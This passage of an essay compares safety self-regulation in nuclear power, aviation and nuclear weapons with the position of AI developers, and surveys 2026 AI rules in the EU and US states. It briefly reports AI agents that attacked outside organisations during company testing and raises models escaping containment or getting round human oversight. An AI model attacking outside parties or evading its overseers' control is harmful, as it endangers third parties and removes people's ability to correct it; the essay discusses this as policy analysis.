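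INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies, to compare plants with the industry's best practice instead of the legal minimum. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, INPO keeps its reports confidential but can put pressure on companies because its ratings affect a plant's insurance premiums and it can take unresolved problems to the owner's board. Some members resisted for the first five years. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's management in a letter to its directors, and the chief executive soon left.

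Nuclear plant operators had good reason to care about one another's plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the surprising success of self-regulation in an industry where one more serious accident could have turned the public against every plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, adds that federal law made the operators share the cost of a large accident at any plant, and that a company outside INPO would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance.

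Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that a year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60% of the time, and by the late 2000s more than 90%. Running time is a better measure of reliability than of safety, and other things changed over the same period. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters and stricter regulation, and argues that Congress weakened it in the 1990s. The watchdog POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* found that the regulator had let serious safety problems go unfixed for years.

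INPO's members could also miss a glaring danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a steel lining about one centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The regulator had considered ordering an earlier shutdown to inspect the reactor, but let the plant run for several more weeks.

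### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that good management could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to another before anyone can step in.

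Three Mile Island was his main example. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Other instruments made them think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that would have protected it.

More safeguards do not always help, because they add parts that can fail in new ways. In 1966 a piece of metal fitted as a safety feature came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power.

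Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, including air traffic control, a nuclear plant and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and, in an emergency, defer to whoever knows most about the problem.

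Commercial aviation provides the best support for this research. Airliners are complex, and crews have little time to recover from a failure. Yet Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying had fallen 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and an agency separate from the regulator investigates crashes.

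Perrow pointed out that airlines have unusually strong reasons to be safe: crashes are public, their victims can include politicians and executives, and frightened passengers stop flying. The industry also learned from thousands of crashes and near misses, which an organisation facing an existential hazard could not do.

An "inevitable" accident can also be rare. An operation with a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster is very safe for anyone who takes part once. But if the world performs it ten million times a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 63%. An industry can survive air crashes at that rate, but humanity could not survive existential disasters that often.

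In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American nuclear arsenal to compare the two theories. No weapon had ever exploded by accident, which seems to favour the Berkeley researchers, but he found many near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters before an officer stopped them.

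Even in aviation, organisations sometimes fail to learn from near misses. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other there, including 85 when they were extremely close, but nobody had acted on the pattern.

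### Conditions that recur

Success stories are a selected sample, just as disasters are, so the table also lists cases where each condition was not enough.

| Condition | Where it helped | Where it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap remedy | Large asteroids, CERN's review, INPO | Boeing could easily have made its software compare two sensors |
| A measurable hazard | Large asteroids, the ozone layer | NASA measured the damage to the shuttle's seals and kept flying |
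| One payer, or a shared reputation | NASA's search, American nuclear operators | NASA missed its goal for smaller asteroids, and Japan's nuclear operators had their own safety body before Fukushima |
| Outside inspection | INPO, commercial aviation | Davis-Besse, the 737 MAX |
| A substitute that keeps the business profitable | CFCs after 1986 | CFCs around 1980 |

No condition is enough by itself, and some work only together. DuPont's substitutes became attractive once regulation was likely, and regulators could set limits because scientists could measure the damage. Inspections of the nuclear operators worked better when an insurer or a board acted on the results.

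The asteroid and ozone cases are evidence against the claim that organisations always neglect unprecedented dangers. They are weaker evidence about organisations that would have to give up something valuable. NASA could look for asteroids without cancelling a major mission, CERN kept its collider, and the nuclear companies kept their plants. DuPont gave up a product, but it had another to sell to the same customers.

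AI developers meet some of these conditions. They share a reputation, and testers can measure some dangerous abilities. But nobody knows a cheap way to keep a much more capable system under control, and waiting for one is expensive. The American nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI developers lack. In 1979 most of them sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so they could help another plant without losing customers.

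### New rules for AI developers

Governments have begun to add outside inspection and penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

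In late August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which come before any formal case. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to the 29th, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the 24th. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed that the office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had attacked outside organisations. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

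Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened while the companies were testing (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the threat of a fine still gives a developer a reason to contain its models. But the Commission could not step in until containment had failed, which would be too late if the model could cause an existential catastrophe.

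American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The largest developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

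These laws make it harder for a company to keep its evidence secret, as DuPont did with C8, but they do much less to make carelessness expensive. A $3 million penalty is about half an hour's revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, the largest developers must hire independent auditors every year (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*). The law also covers danger from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability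 bill*). Legislators delayed the audits from 2027 to 2028 and added a provision that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue.

TechNet has a point about the missing standards, but their absence is also a reason to write some. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with its own framework, so a developer with weak rules could pass by following them. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor the same reason to be lenient that New York's vehicle inspectors had.

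The White House accord, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of independent directors, but it does not specify a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. INPO also began as a voluntary body, but insurers and a federal regulator backed it.

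| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Incentive it changes | Incentive it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August | A careless company can lose money and its European market | Developers can still gain by taking risks during testing |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Hiding an incident becomes riskier | Companies can still gain by writing weak frameworks |
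| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Hiding dangers from internal use becomes riskier | Paying the penalty may cost less than taking more care |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Ban on false safety claims starts in 2027, audits in 2028 | Breaking a published framework becomes riskier | Auditors may want to please the developers that hire them |
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Signatories risk embarrassment if they break a public promise | No company pays a penalty for ignoring it |

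Congress could still override the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would bar states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that are stricter than the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but Democrats will control both houses from January. At a debate in December, a Republican legislator from Utah opposed a three-year block on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

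Whatever Congress decides, these rules do little about the race among AI companies. Virkkunen has warned that competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The laws apply to all the largest developers in a market, so obeying them puts none at much of a disadvantage. But a company that delays a model for longer than the law requires still loses ground to its rivals. No law in Europe or the United States yet sets a common pace for AI development, as the Montreal Protocol did for cutting CFCs.
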